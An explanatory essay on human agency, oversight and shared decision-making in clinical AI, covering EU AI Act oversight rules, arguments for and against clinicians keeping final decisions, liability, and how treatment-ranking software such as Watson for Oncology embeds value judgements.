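# Human agency and shared decision-making in clinical care that uses AI

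## What do human agency and shared decision-making mean in clinical care?

Clinical AI is software, built on machine learning, that informs or carries out diagnosis, prognosis, triage or treatment. Much of it is decision support, which advises a clinician, who then acts. It may mark a suspicious patch on a scan, estimate a patient's chance of dying within a year, or rank the treatments for a cancer. The spread of clinical AI has raised the question of who should decide on a patient's care. Ethicists and official bodies have mostly answered that humans should stay in control of what the software does, and that doctors and patients should make decisions together. The call for shared decisions is decades older than the software, and keeping doctors in control of the software does not ensure that patients are included in decisions.

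In an imagined consultation, a 66-year-old bus driver has intermediate-risk prostate cancer. Before he arrives, the hospital's software has processed his biopsy, scan and blood results and ranked his options: surgery, then radiotherapy, then regular monitoring with treatment only if the cancer grows. His urologist has twelve minutes. She reads the ranking, sees nothing wrong with it, and tells him that surgery gives him the best chance. She explains the risks of the operation, including leaking urine, and he signs the form. They never discuss that this risk is lower with the other options. For a man who drives for hours at a time, that might matter more than a small difference in survival.

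People who insist that "a human must decide" may mean that a human must form the judgement, authorise the action, or answer for the result. In the urologist's case, the judgement that surgery was best came largely from the software, and she reviewed it without redoing it. She and the patient both authorised the operation, the patient by signing and the urologist by booking it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) ties responsibility to how much control a person had over an outcome and how far they could foresee it. On that basis, responsibility generally falls to the treating clinician, unless the technology has a fault that the clinician could not have foreseen or discovered. The urologist therefore answers for a judgement to which she contributed little. Requiring a signature, or a person to hold responsible, does not ensure that a human formed the judgement.

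### Agency, autonomy and oversight

Agency is the capacity to form a judgement from one's own reasons and act on it, which takes more than permission to say yes or no. The urologist has that permission, because hospital policy allows her an override (a clinician's decision not to follow the software's recommendation) whenever she sees fit. But suppose the screen shows her the ranking without showing which outcome it maximises or how well the software has performed on men like this one. She would then have at most a hunch as a reason to disagree. Or suppose she has all that information but not the twenty minutes she needs to work through it. Or suppose accepting the ranking takes one click, rejecting it takes a written justification, and her head of department reviews each month's overrides with the doctors responsible. In each case she could still overrule the software, but she would have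 lost most of the agency that the power to overrule was meant to protect.

The shortage of time, at least, is plausible. Millenson's *As Shared Decision-Making Ails, AI May Save This Human Interaction* cites American Medical Association figures showing that in the 1980s, 80% of US physicians worked in practices of ten or fewer doctors, the great majority of them private. By 2024, only 42% were in private practice, and about one in five worked in a practice of 50 or more doctors. Millenson argues that individual doctors are less and less likely to control their own time.

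Clinicians can also lose agency without outside pressure. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. A urologist with enough time and a tolerant boss may still stop looking for alternatives once she sees an AI's ranking.

Autonomy is a person's right and ability to direct their own life and care. In medical ethics, that person is usually the patient. (Engineers also use the word for a machine's ability to act without human approval, which is more safely called "software autonomy".) The bus driver kept the right, since he could have refused the operation, but he could not use it well because he did not know what his options were. Some philosophers add that people direct themselves through their relationships, which can support or suppress their ability to do so. They call this view relational autonomy.

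Human oversight is the set of arrangements by which a person can monitor, question, correct or stop a system. Whereas agency belongs to a person, oversight is something that a manufacturer or a hospital sets up, and it can take quite different forms. The European Commission's expert group on AI distinguished three in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*:

- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The urologist accepts or rejects each ranking before anything happens to the patient.
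- With a human on the loop, people intervene while designing the system and then monitor it in operation. A hospital team might check every month how patients fared under the software's recommendations and correct or suspend it if results slipped, without anyone approving each case.
- With a human in command, people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it, if at all. The hospital might allow the software for newly diagnosed cancers and forbid it for cancers that have come back.

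The three models are not ranked, and one hospital could use all of them at once. The expert group said that human intervention in every decision cycle, as in the human-in-the-loop model, is often neither possible nor desirable. It asked for more testing and stricter governance where people can exercise less oversight. Human-on-the-loop monitoring allows delegated action, meaning a clinical act that software carries out without a human approving that case. How far such delegation should go depends on the act and on the software's level of autonomy. The three models describe the point at which someone can intervene. They do not address whether that person has the time and knowledge to do it well, and they give the patient no specific role.

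### From paternalism to shared decisions

The patient's role in decisions has a separate history. The medical ethicist Jay Katz, whom Millenson quotes, called patient self-determination "a radical break with medical practices" that teachers had handed down to students for more than two thousand years. The older practice was paternalism, which *Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines as doing what is in someone's best interests against their expressed preference. It is soft when the person's capacity to decide, or their information, is reduced, and hard when the person is competent and informed. The urologist left the bus driver out in a more ordinary way, by never asking for a preference. That was not paternalism by this definition, because the bus driver had expressed no preference for her to go against.

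In 1982 a US presidential commission on ethics in medicine endorsed shared decision-making as "the appropriate ideal for patient-professional relationships". It called on doctors both to respect and to enhance their patients' capacity to exercise autonomy wisely. A doctor who gives a patient a leaflet and no further help arguably respects that capacity but does little to enhance it.

*Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel, 1992) gives the best-known account of how much a doctor might contribute to a decision, and its models can be applied to the bus driver. Under the paternalistic model, the urologist works out what is best for him and presents the information that will lead him to agree. She acts as his guardian, and the model is broader than the dictionary sense of paternalism because he need not have a preference for her to override. Under the informative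 model, she gives him all the relevant facts, he supplies the values, and she carries out whatever he picks. That works if he already knows how he weighs staying continent against a few percentage points of survival. Most people have never had to think about it, so under the interpretive model she helps him find out what he cares about and which option fits, without judging his priorities. Under the deliberative model, she may also argue with him, as a friend or teacher might, about which health-related values are worth pursuing, provided that she persuades and does not coerce.

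The Emanuels preferred the deliberative model. Its risk is that doctors may present their own values as advice. The Emanuels acknowledged a similar risk in the interpretive model, too. A doctor with little time and limited talent for the task may impose her own values while believing that she is describing the patient's.

Shared decision-making is a process in which clinician and patient exchange evidence and values and choose an option together. Writers differ on which of the Emanuels' models it fits. More commonly, the doctor is also understood to help the patient work out what he wants and to offer a view on what would serve it, which is closer to the interpretive model, with some deliberation. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* instead uses the term for the informative model, in which the doctor provides information and the patient provides values. The difference matters for software because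 a good enough program could replace the doctor's contribution if it consisted only of facts.

Glyn Elwyn and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure that clinicians can follow, and their 2017 revision has three steps. In team talk, the clinician explains that there is a choice to make, offers support in making it, and asks about the patient's goals. The bus driver's job would have come up at this step. In option talk, the clinician and patient compare the alternatives, including the chances of benefit and harm, in terms the patient can understand. A patient decision aid often helps here by setting out options, outcomes and uncertainties so that the patient can compare them against personal priorities. In decision talk, they arrive at a choice that reflects the patient's informed preferences, guided by the clinician's experience. Elwyn's group intended the sequence to be flexible, and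 a conversation may well return to goals after the patient has seen the options.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* (Macri and Roberts, 2023) describes much the same process but makes the order more explicit. The clinician first makes sure the patient understands the illness, then asks what matters to him and why, and only then presents options with their risks and benefits. The bus driver's consultation reversed this order, since the ranking existed before anyone had asked him anything.

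### How it differs from informed consent

The bus driver gave consent. He heard what the operation involved and what could go wrong, and nobody forced him. Informed consent is the legal and ethical requirement that a patient who knows enough about a particular intervention authorise it before it is carried out. Shared decision-making concerns the earlier question of how that intervention was chosen. It can also lead to a decision not to intervene, in which case there is no consent form to sign.

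Shared decision-making and informed consent overlap. Macri and Roberts treat the shared conversation as part of what makes legal consent work, and the law in some countries has moved in that direction. Since the *Montgomery* judgment of 2015, doctors in the United Kingdom have had to tell patients about reasonable alternatives as well as the material risks of the proposed treatment. A British urologist who behaved like the one in the example would therefore have a weak legal defence. Even so, a doctor can disclose every alternative without learning what the patient cares about.

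Many consultations stop at consent or just beyond it, so there is often no shared decision-making for AI to undermine. Millenson reports that 18 members of a US federal agency's learning community on shared decision-making acknowledged that many doctors still count "Let's do this option, sound OK?" as a shared decision. He also cites a review of cancer care in which physicians regarded making the decision, and taking responsibility for it, as part of their professional identity. Oncologists were less open to sharing the decision when a patient resisted their recommendation, which is when sharing it would matter.

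### What the official texts require

The World Health Organization's non-binding 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, puts the protection of autonomy first among its six principles. Under this principle, humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. The degree of oversight can vary with risk, provided it stays meaningful, and clinicians should be able to override an AI system. The guidance also calls for valid consent and for systems designed to help providers and patients make informed decisions. It gives patients a larger role than the other two main official texts do.

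UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in the same year, is also non-binding but more direct. Under it, people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and in health care humans should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, with AI assisting. Read literally, that rules out much delegated action, including a program that diagnoses an eye disease from a photograph with no doctor looking at it. The text does not specify which human must decide, so a doctor who decided everything alone would satisfy the clause on final decisions. The Recommendation gives patients a role of their own mainly in developing the software and in consenting to the use of their data.

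The European Union's AI Act is law, and its demands are more limited than people often suppose. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be in a position, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
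- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state.

This list does not require a clinician to approve each output. Article 14 does require at least two people to separately verify remote biometric identifications, so the legislators could have written a similar rule for medicine but did not. The provision on automation bias is also modest, since a urologist can be fully aware of the bias and still give in to it. A complaint about the twelve minutes would have to start with Article 26, which requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

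Article 14 protects the role of the overseer, who in a hospital will normally be the clinician. It covers patients only implicitly, among the people whose health, safety and fundamental rights the oversight is meant to protect. A hospital could comply with every point in the list without ever asking patients what they want.

None of this applies to medical systems yet. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that an AI medical tool counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI-enabled devices meet both conditions, and the exceptions are products that their makers may certify themselves, such as certain devices in the lowest risk class. Whether programs that draft a doctor's notes qualify is disputed.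 The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for qualifying devices, including Article 14, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed separately in the Act's Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients.

Even after August 2028, the new duties will not cover every system. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date may keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The European Parliament and Council also told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit particular requirements because device law already protects people equally well. It may limit the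 human-oversight article, among others.

A separate reform of device law could shrink the coverage further. *Regolamenti dispositivi*, published by AboutPharma, describes a Commission proposal to move software that informs or guides care in non-serious situations into the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare conformity themselves. Such software would then fail the second condition for being high-risk, and Article 14 would not apply to it. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to remove AI Act requirements that duplicate device law and ensure that health institutions have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing bodies whose members would lose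 some of this work, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The committee's position is not law, and the date for medical devices remains 2 August 2028.

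## Why should a clinician keep the final decision?

UNESCO's rule that a human should take the final decision doesn't specify which human. The *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), from the medical profession's international body, the World Medical Association, calls for a "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician must review every AI output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects care. Doctors have an obvious interest in keeping that authority, so the reasons for it need checking. There are four common arguments. Two depend on better results for patients and would fail if software did better alone, while the other two are meant to hold even then.

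### Clinicians catch errors

The most common argument treats the clinician as a safety check:

1. Clinical AI sometimes gives wrong advice.
2. A clinician who reviews the advice will notice and correct some of those errors.
3. The clinician will do less harm by rejecting good advice than they prevent by rejecting bad advice.
4. Therefore, patients are safer when a clinician has the final decision.

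People who make this argument often leave out premise 3, although the conclusion depends on it. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and doctors correct half of its errors, or five. Their review helps only if they wrongly overrule the software in fewer than five of the other 90 cases. If a better program is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, correcting half of its errors fixes one case, and a single mistaken override among the other 98 cancels the gain.

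Let *e* be the share of cases in which the software errs, *c* the share of those errors that the clinician catches, and *w* the share of correct advice that the clinician rejects. Review helps only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*. As the software improves and *e* falls, a clinician's review can therefore start to do more harm than good, even if *c* and *w* stay the same. This assumes that all mistakes do equal harm and that a clinician who spots an error then chooses correctly. In practice, catching one tenfold overdose may outweigh many needless scans.

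Premise 2 also has a weakness, because a checker is useful only if the two parties make different mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this point about language models that hospitals use to catch doctors' errors, and it applies equally when clinicians check software. If a tumour is so faint that both the radiologist and the software miss it, the second reading doesn't help. A clinician who has already seen the software's answer is also not an independent reader. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that clinicians make "false confirmation" errors in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. In these errors, the machine's agreement reinforces a clinician's wrong first impression.

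The evidence does not show that clinicians automatically make better decisions than AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials in which doctors using AI did not clearly beat the AI working alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined cases where radiologists overrode software that had found no clot in the lung and diagnosed one. In 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days, radiologist and software agreed that there was no clot. Some clots may have dissolved with treatment, so the overrides were not necessarily wrong. But a hospital cannot assume that premise 3 is true and has to check it for each task and each tool.

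### Clinicians know facts that the software never received

1. The best option for a patient often depends on facts that are missing from the software's data.
2. The treating clinician knows those facts or can find them out.
3. The clinician can use them to improve on the software's advice.
4. Therefore, the clinician should have the final decision.

For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about an imagined drug-recommendation tool. One physician listed reasons why the best drug on paper may be the wrong one to prescribe. The patient may have early dementia and forget a pill due three times a day. They may have no car to get to the pharmacy, be unable to read, or distrust doctors after a bad experience. The physician said those things are not "on a problem list or chart".

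Clinicians also know what their own clinic can manage. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians planned care with and without a language model's suggestions. They often used only some of the suggestions. A model can list every textbook test and referral, but a doctor has to fit them into a short visit and a limited budget. Still, the physicians' adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% when they saw the suggestions. Working alone, they had mostly fallen short by omitting steps such as safety checks before treatment. The physicians and the model each contributed something the other lacked, although nine physicians is a very small sample and following a guideline doesn't necessarily make a patient better.

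Premise 1 gets weaker as AI systems read more of the record. A program with access to pharmacy data could detect that a patient never collects their pills, and one that listened to the consultation would record the remark about the car. ICT&Health's *Why medicine won't make it without AI doctors* reports that one in seven UK doctors already uses software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Premise 2 is also less secure than it sounds, since the bus driver's urologist could have learned about his job with one question but never asked it.

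An AI will lack some facts because nobody would think to record them. In *Dr AI will see you now*, the anaesthetist Ronald Dworkin (2025) recalls an operation that ended with a needle missing. The staff had to find it or X-ray the patient, who urgently needed a blocked breathing tube removed. A few days earlier, Dworkin had seen the surgeon kissing a nurse in the hospital car park. The surgeon had apparently since jilted her, and she was now assisting him. Dworkin had heard her rip open a packet of sutures in a fury. He guessed that another packet had flown off unnoticed, and he found it in a basin with the needle. No designer would have given a program the information about the car park, but an anaesthetist who had parked elsewhere would not have known it either. People sometimes know an odd, decisive fact, but it is partly luck whether the treating clinician is the one who knows it.

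A clinician who knows something important that the software doesn't may not need the final decision if there is a good way to add that fact to the software's calculation. Most current designs don't have one. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, describe a system that recommends starting insulin on the basis of coded data. A doctor who knows that the patient would struggle with insulin can only accept the recommendation or reject it and start again. Lawton and colleagues would prefer software that predicts the results of each treatment and leaves the recommendation to a conversation between doctor and patient. The software's missing information is at least as good a reason for that kind of redesign as for giving clinicians a veto.

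### Someone must answer to the patient

1. Patients are entitled to have someone explain a decision about their care, answer for it, and make amends if it was careless.
2. Software cannot do this.
3. Only a clinician who took the final decision can do it.
4. Therefore, a clinician must take the final decision.

Few people dispute premise 2, since a program that can print an explanation still cannot lose a licence or pay damages. Premise 3 is harder to defend. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, an article on AI in gastroenterology, places ultimate responsibility with both health professionals and the institutions that deploy the AI. If an institution can answer to the patient, the treating clinician need not.

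*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* separates three ideas that premise 3 runs together. Responsibility covers a person's duties and what they contributed to the outcome. Accountability covers the ways in which they have to explain and document what they did. Liability is the legal consequence after harm. Different parties can carry each of these: a doctor might explain what happened while the manufacturer fixes the fault and the hospital pays. The same article sets out three ways for the law to assign liability:

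- Under a reliance model, clinicians who reasonably follow a certified system get partial protection. That may encourage automation bias.
- Under a deviance model, clinicians stay fully liable because the AI is only a tool. Developers and hospitals can then pass on risks that they control.
- Under a no-fault model, insurance or a collective fund compensates the patient without proof that any individual was to blame. Without strong regulation, nobody has much reason to be careful.

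Only the deviance model places all responsibility on the clinician. There are still reasons to involve the clinician who sees the patient. Patients may want to hear the reasons for a decision from someone they have met, and a person who expects to explain a decision has reason to think about it first. But clinicians can explain decisions they did not make, as doctors regularly do when a national body declines to fund a drug.

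### Responsibility without control

A machine that learns may do harm that its users, designers and owners could not have controlled. Since blame depends on control, there can then be nobody to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* credits this idea to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who called the result a responsibility gap.

In hospitals, the more immediate danger is that someone is blamed for something they did not control. Lawton and colleagues call that person a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. A doctor using the diabetes system they describe may not know that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups. She did not choose its training data and cannot see how it reached its advice. Lawton and colleagues compare her to the drivers in many Tesla crashes in which Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact.

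A patient harmed by care that used AI would probably still sue the doctor and her employer. Lawton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, under the law of England and Wales, a negligence claim against a clinician requires less evidence than a claim against a manufacturer, for which the patient must identify and prove a defect. Software sold without hardware may not count as a product. The hospital usually pays, but only if the doctor is found to be at fault. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a doctor risks a malpractice suit if she negligently follows flawed advice from AI, and may also risk one if she disregards a tool that has become standard practice.

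Physicians are aware that they remain responsible for what they prescribe when an AI recommends it. Mansi and colleagues showed their 19 interviewees a mock-up of a hospital record with an AI's drug recommendation and asked them to talk through what they would do. One said, "I'm the prescribing physician, it's still 100% on me," and would feel safer after talking to the patient's endocrinologist and documenting the conversation. Another pointed out that the physician's licence was at risk, not the AI's.

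US medical record systems already make physicians click through certain drug warnings, and the click is kept as proof that they accepted responsibility. The interviewees did not know whether opening an AI recommendation would count in the same way, and this uncertainty would lead them to avoid opening it. They were also wary of the feedback features that are supposed to improve the tool. One would rather email the medical director about an error than report it through the software, for fear of becoming liable for errors they failed to catch. If many doctors did the same, fear of liability would discourage the oversight that liability is supposed to encourage.

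The 19 participants were responding to a hypothetical product, and the researchers found some of them through their own contacts. The interviews record what physicians believe about the law, which may differ from what a court would decide, but those beliefs are what matter for predicting whether physicians will use a feedback button.

One remedy is to match each party's liability to its degree of control. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, found some support for this among ethicists and clinicians. The World Medical Association insists that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment always lies with the physician, but it also wants liability to reflect each party's role in design, deployment and use. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for clinicians and software companies to share the risk through insurance. According to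 the California State Assembly's analysis, a 2026 bill, AB 2575, would stop a company that developed or used an AI tool from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden it.

### Judgement as a professional duty

1. By taking on a patient, a clinician promises to use their own judgement for that patient's good.
2. Deciding what should be done for a patient is a moral judgement, which software cannot make.
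3. A clinician who approves an output that they cannot assess has not made that judgement.
4. Therefore, such approval breaks the promise, and the clinician must keep a final decision that is really theirs.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues give a full version of this argument, which they take from the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino. He held that medicine has an "internal morality" that comes from the meeting between a sick person and someone who has publicly committed to help. In his account, a clinician must answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Software can help with the first two, but the third calls for practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*. On this view, the urologist failed the bus driver even if surgery was his best option. Writing about African health systems in *Beyond the Algorithm*, Mussie (2026)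 describes the same failure. Human oversight stays formally in place but loses its substance, and practitioners become accountable for reasoning that was not their own.

Assessing an AI tool's output has to mean something like knowing how the tool performs on similar patients and whether this patient is unusual in a way that matters, rather than retracing the calculation. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without a settled account of how it relieves pain, and Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, point out that evidence-based medicine mostly tests whether something works, not why. Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that when human colleagues contribute to a decision, each can in principle explain their part, whereas nobody can reconstruct what an opaque system did. That is a good objection to opaque tools, but it would not apply to a tool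 whose reasons a doctor could check.

A harder problem is that patients may be harmed by preserving the clinician's integrity. If a program set antibiotic doses better on its own than with doctors reviewing it, and the reviews led to one extra death per thousand patients, should doctors keep reviewing because that is what being a doctor means? Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that when a tool demonstrably reduces errors, declining to use it without justification is itself a professional failure. But they think the duty is to consult the tool, not defer to it, because accuracy across a population does not settle what is right for one person.

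That answer works only if the clinician's judgement improves the decision for the individual patient, so it depends on the earlier argument about missing facts. If the judgement doesn't improve the decision, the patient is worse off, mainly for the sake of the doctor's conscience. Some patients might accept that because they want a person who takes up the case as their own. But then the justification is the patient's wish, and another patient could choose differently.

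Funer and Wiesing distinguish more convincingly between patients' autonomy and doctors'. Patients may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none, because their lives are their own, whereas doctors have discretion only because it helps them serve patients. They call this discretion a "purposeful autonomy" and accept that hospitals may restrict it where some other means serves patients better. In 2024 they argued that physicians still needed it because of AI's limitations. On their account, the fourth argument depends on results. It still has some force against hospitals, because a hospital that asks a clinician to decide should not put her in a position where she can only pretend to.

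### The case for giving software more of the decision

Charlotte Blease, a philosopher by training and an associate professor of health informatics at Uppsala University, thinks most of this debate starts from too flattering a picture of doctors. In her book *Dr Bot* (2025), she argues that AI could save lives that human medicine is losing. In *Could AI Save More Lives Than a Real Doctor?*, she attributes more than 250,000 US deaths a year to medical error, a figure other researchers dispute. She adds that patients are offered evidence-based treatment only about half the time and that a new biomedical article appears every 39 seconds, too fast for any doctor to keep up. AI makes mistakes too, but she thinks what matters is whether it makes fewer than doctors do. She cites a study of 50 cases, ten of them rare conditions, in which a chatbot named 90% of the rare diseases within eight suggestions.

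Blease concedes that software can be biased. In one 2024 study, ChatGPT recommended fewer scans for Black patients than for white ones. But she considers it easier to correct a program than the split-second decisions of doctors under pressure. She also cites research since the 1960s in which patients told computers embarrassing things that they might have kept from a doctor. This challenges the argument that clinicians should keep the final decision because they know the patient better.

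Dworkin takes her to mean that AI should replace doctors, at least in primary care. Some of her own statements are milder. She told ICT&Health that AI could "complement, not replace, our humanity". She also raised concerns about privacy, inequality and jobs in an interview for Uppsala University's *AI saves more lives than doctors* (2025).

Dworkin replies that judgement means getting from a general concept back to the individual case, and that AI can't do this because it has only words to work with. He once suspected a patient of lying about recent cocaine use, which can be dangerous under anaesthetic, and got the truth by telling the patient he would die if he was lying. Dworkin asserts that no AI could have done this, but he doesn't test the claim. If Blease is right about candour, the patient might have told a machine the truth when first asked.

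*Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a 2026 review, objects that even a system with 90% accuracy will harm a good number of people. That is true, but a doctor with 80% accuracy will harm twice as many.

A better reply is that the tests measure only part of what clinicians do. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) responds to Microsoft's announcement that its diagnostic system had solved 85.5% of 304 published cases, against 20% for 21 experienced physicians. These were written cases, with no patient to examine or persuade. The results are strong evidence about diagnosing difficult cases on paper, and they weaken the argument that a clinician is needed to catch errors in that task. They do not show whether surgery or radiotherapy suits a man who drives a bus. Funer and Wiesing's test would favour Blease on any task where software alone serves patients better,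 but that has to be shown for each task.

### What clinicians need in order to decide

Funer and Wiesing argue that a clinician who keeps the final decision can only really make it with sufficient information, sufficient competence, and the freedom to deviate from the software in justified cases. Hospitals have to help meet all three conditions.

The information condition requires someone to evaluate the tool before clinicians start using it, including its training data and the evidence that it benefits patients. A hospital that buys a tool should see that evaluation or commission its own. Clinicians then need enough information to judge a particular output, and how much they need depends on how badly a mistake could harm the patient. They do not always need a full explanation, though one helps if the output contradicts a clinical guideline.

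Clinicians need training to use AI competently. They have to understand error rates, recognise poor input data, know which task the tool was built for, notice how relying on it affects their own skills, and explain all this to patients. The World Medical Association wants health-care organisations to provide simulation exercises and regular practice so that clinicians can still do essential tasks when the software fails. Some writers covered in *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* argue that nobody can properly assign responsibility for AI to physicians who have not been trained in it.

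Freedom to deviate from the software's recommendations is the easiest condition to grant on paper, but it can be hard to use in practice. Funer and Wiesing warn that recommendations can become "quasi-commands" when doctors fear being sued for departing from them. Short staffing can have the same effect, because agreeing is quicker than checking. To protect this freedom, a hospital would have to give clinicians time for review and legal backing for reasonable overrides, and keep financial targets out of the decision. It would not have to accept arbitrary overrides, since Funer and Wiesing give doctors no right to ignore a tool that helps patients. It can ask doctors to explain their decisions, provided that it also asks those who agree with the software.

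The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced, aims to protect health professionals' independent judgement when they override AI. It would forbid employers to punish them for overriding AI and would require training, according to Policy Soup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*. MeriTalk reported that Markey told a Senate hearing about nurses who could not override decision software without permission. The Senate sent the bill to committee in October 2025. A ban on retaliation would not give clinicians more time to check the software's advice, and saving their time is one of the main reasons hospitals buy it.

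## Whose values does a treatment recommendation contain?

A clinician with time, training and legal backing can still misread a recommendation if she doesn't know what goal it serves. Software can predict what will probably happen to a patient under each treatment, but before it can rank the treatments, someone has to decide which outcomes count as good and how much each one counts. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares AI to a hammer because both are means to goals that people have to supply.

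### The same predictions can support opposite rankings

In a hypothetical example, a patient with advanced cancer can choose between treatment A, with a median survival of 24 months, and treatment B, with a median survival of 18 months but milder side effects. Health economists represent such differences in side effects with a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is no better than being dead. Suppose life on A has a weight of 0.5 and life on B has 0.8. Multiplying survival by the weight gives quality-adjusted time.

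| What the patient wants | Treatment A | Treatment B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longest survival | 24 months | 18 months | A |
| The most quality-adjusted time | 24 × 0.5 = 12 months | 18 × 0.8 = 14.4 months | B |
| To be alive at 20 months | about 56% | about 46% | A |

The last row assumes that the risk of dying stays the same from month to month, which statisticians call exponential survival. The chance of being alive after *t* months is then 2 to the power of −*t*/*m*, where *m* is the median survival. All three rows use the same predictions about survival and side effects and differ only in the goal.

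A gives more quality-adjusted time than B whenever A's weight divided by B's is greater than 18/24, or 0.75. In the example the ratio is 0.625, so B comes first. A patient who copes well with nausea might give life on A a weight of 0.7. The ratio would then be 0.875, and A would come first, with 16.8 quality-adjusted months to B's 14.4. More scans and blood tests could not establish the right weight for him, because it depends on how he feels about living with the side effects. Published weights often come from surveys of the general public, so a program that uses them ranks treatments by the average of other people's opinions.

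The bus driver's ranking may have had the same problem. If the software ranked treatments by survival alone, it gave no weight to leaking urine. If it used average weights, it counted leaking as no worse for a man who drives for hours than for one who works near a toilet.

### Watson for Oncology

In the 2010s IBM sold hospitals a program called Watson for Oncology that ranked cancer treatments. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) describes how it worked. The program extracted details from the patient's record, and the doctor checked them. It then listed treatments in green if recommended, amber if worth considering and red if not recommended. The ranking used statistics on disease-free survival, meaning survival without the cancer returning. A doctor could also look up side effects such as vomiting and anaemia, but these did not determine the ranking.

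McDougall argued in *Computer knows best?* (2019) that programs like this could push medicine back towards paternalism. Any ranking of treatments contains a judgement about what the treatment is for, and in shared decision-making that judgement should reflect the individual patient's values. A program threatens this if its values are fixed and covert. Watson's values were fixed because it ranked every patient's options by disease-free survival, and they were easy to miss because a green label looks like a medical finding. A doctor who simply relayed the green options would be passing on a value judgement that neither she nor the patient had made.

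McDougall did not want doctors to give up such software, but she called for value-flexible systems, which rank options according to each patient's goals. These systems could support shared decision-making by prompting doctors and patients to discuss values openly.

The values in Watson were harder to identify than the label "disease-free survival" suggests. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American carried, found that the recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. They taught the program which treatments they preferred rather than training it on how long patients lived.

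STAT's reporters watched three of the hospital's oncologists decide what Watson should recommend when bladder cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation specialist said there was too little evidence to know which treatment Watson should mark green, as recommended, but they still had to choose. Andrew Seidman, who led the session, called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it as the product of vast experience. But deciding whether to recommend bladder removal also involves judging how much a small chance of cure is worth, and hospitals elsewhere received that judgement as a colour on a screen.

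### Advice, decisions and a way to measure the effect

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci published three objections to McDougall's argument in 2019. One was that it confused AI with machine learning, which is only one kind of AI. Even if that is true, it does little to weaken the argument, because a fixed goal causes the same problem in a program that learns from data as in one that follows hand-written rules.

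Di Nucci also said that McDougall had overlooked how machine learning could use very large datasets to personalise medicine. Such data could improve a forecast, perhaps by showing that a particular patient would live 30 months on treatment A, but would not show how he feels about spending those months with nausea. Ethicists have proposed software to predict patients' preferences, but the patient would still have to confirm the prediction.

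Di Nucci's best objection was that McDougall had failed to distinguish advice from decisions. Watson gave advice, and the doctor and patient remained free to decide. How reassuring this is depends on how people use the advice, and Di Nucci himself later raised concerns. In their chapter, he and his colleagues observe that Watson supported doctors by producing the answer they were supposed to work out. Hospitals could therefore gradually move from consulting it to following it. They add that IBM's choice of disease-free survival made a contested goal the default, and that companies have a reason to favour outcomes that are easy to count. This is close to McDougall's position. In her reply, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), McDougall denied that her argument was "technoapocalyptic" and repeated that systems like Watson bring both risks and opportunities.

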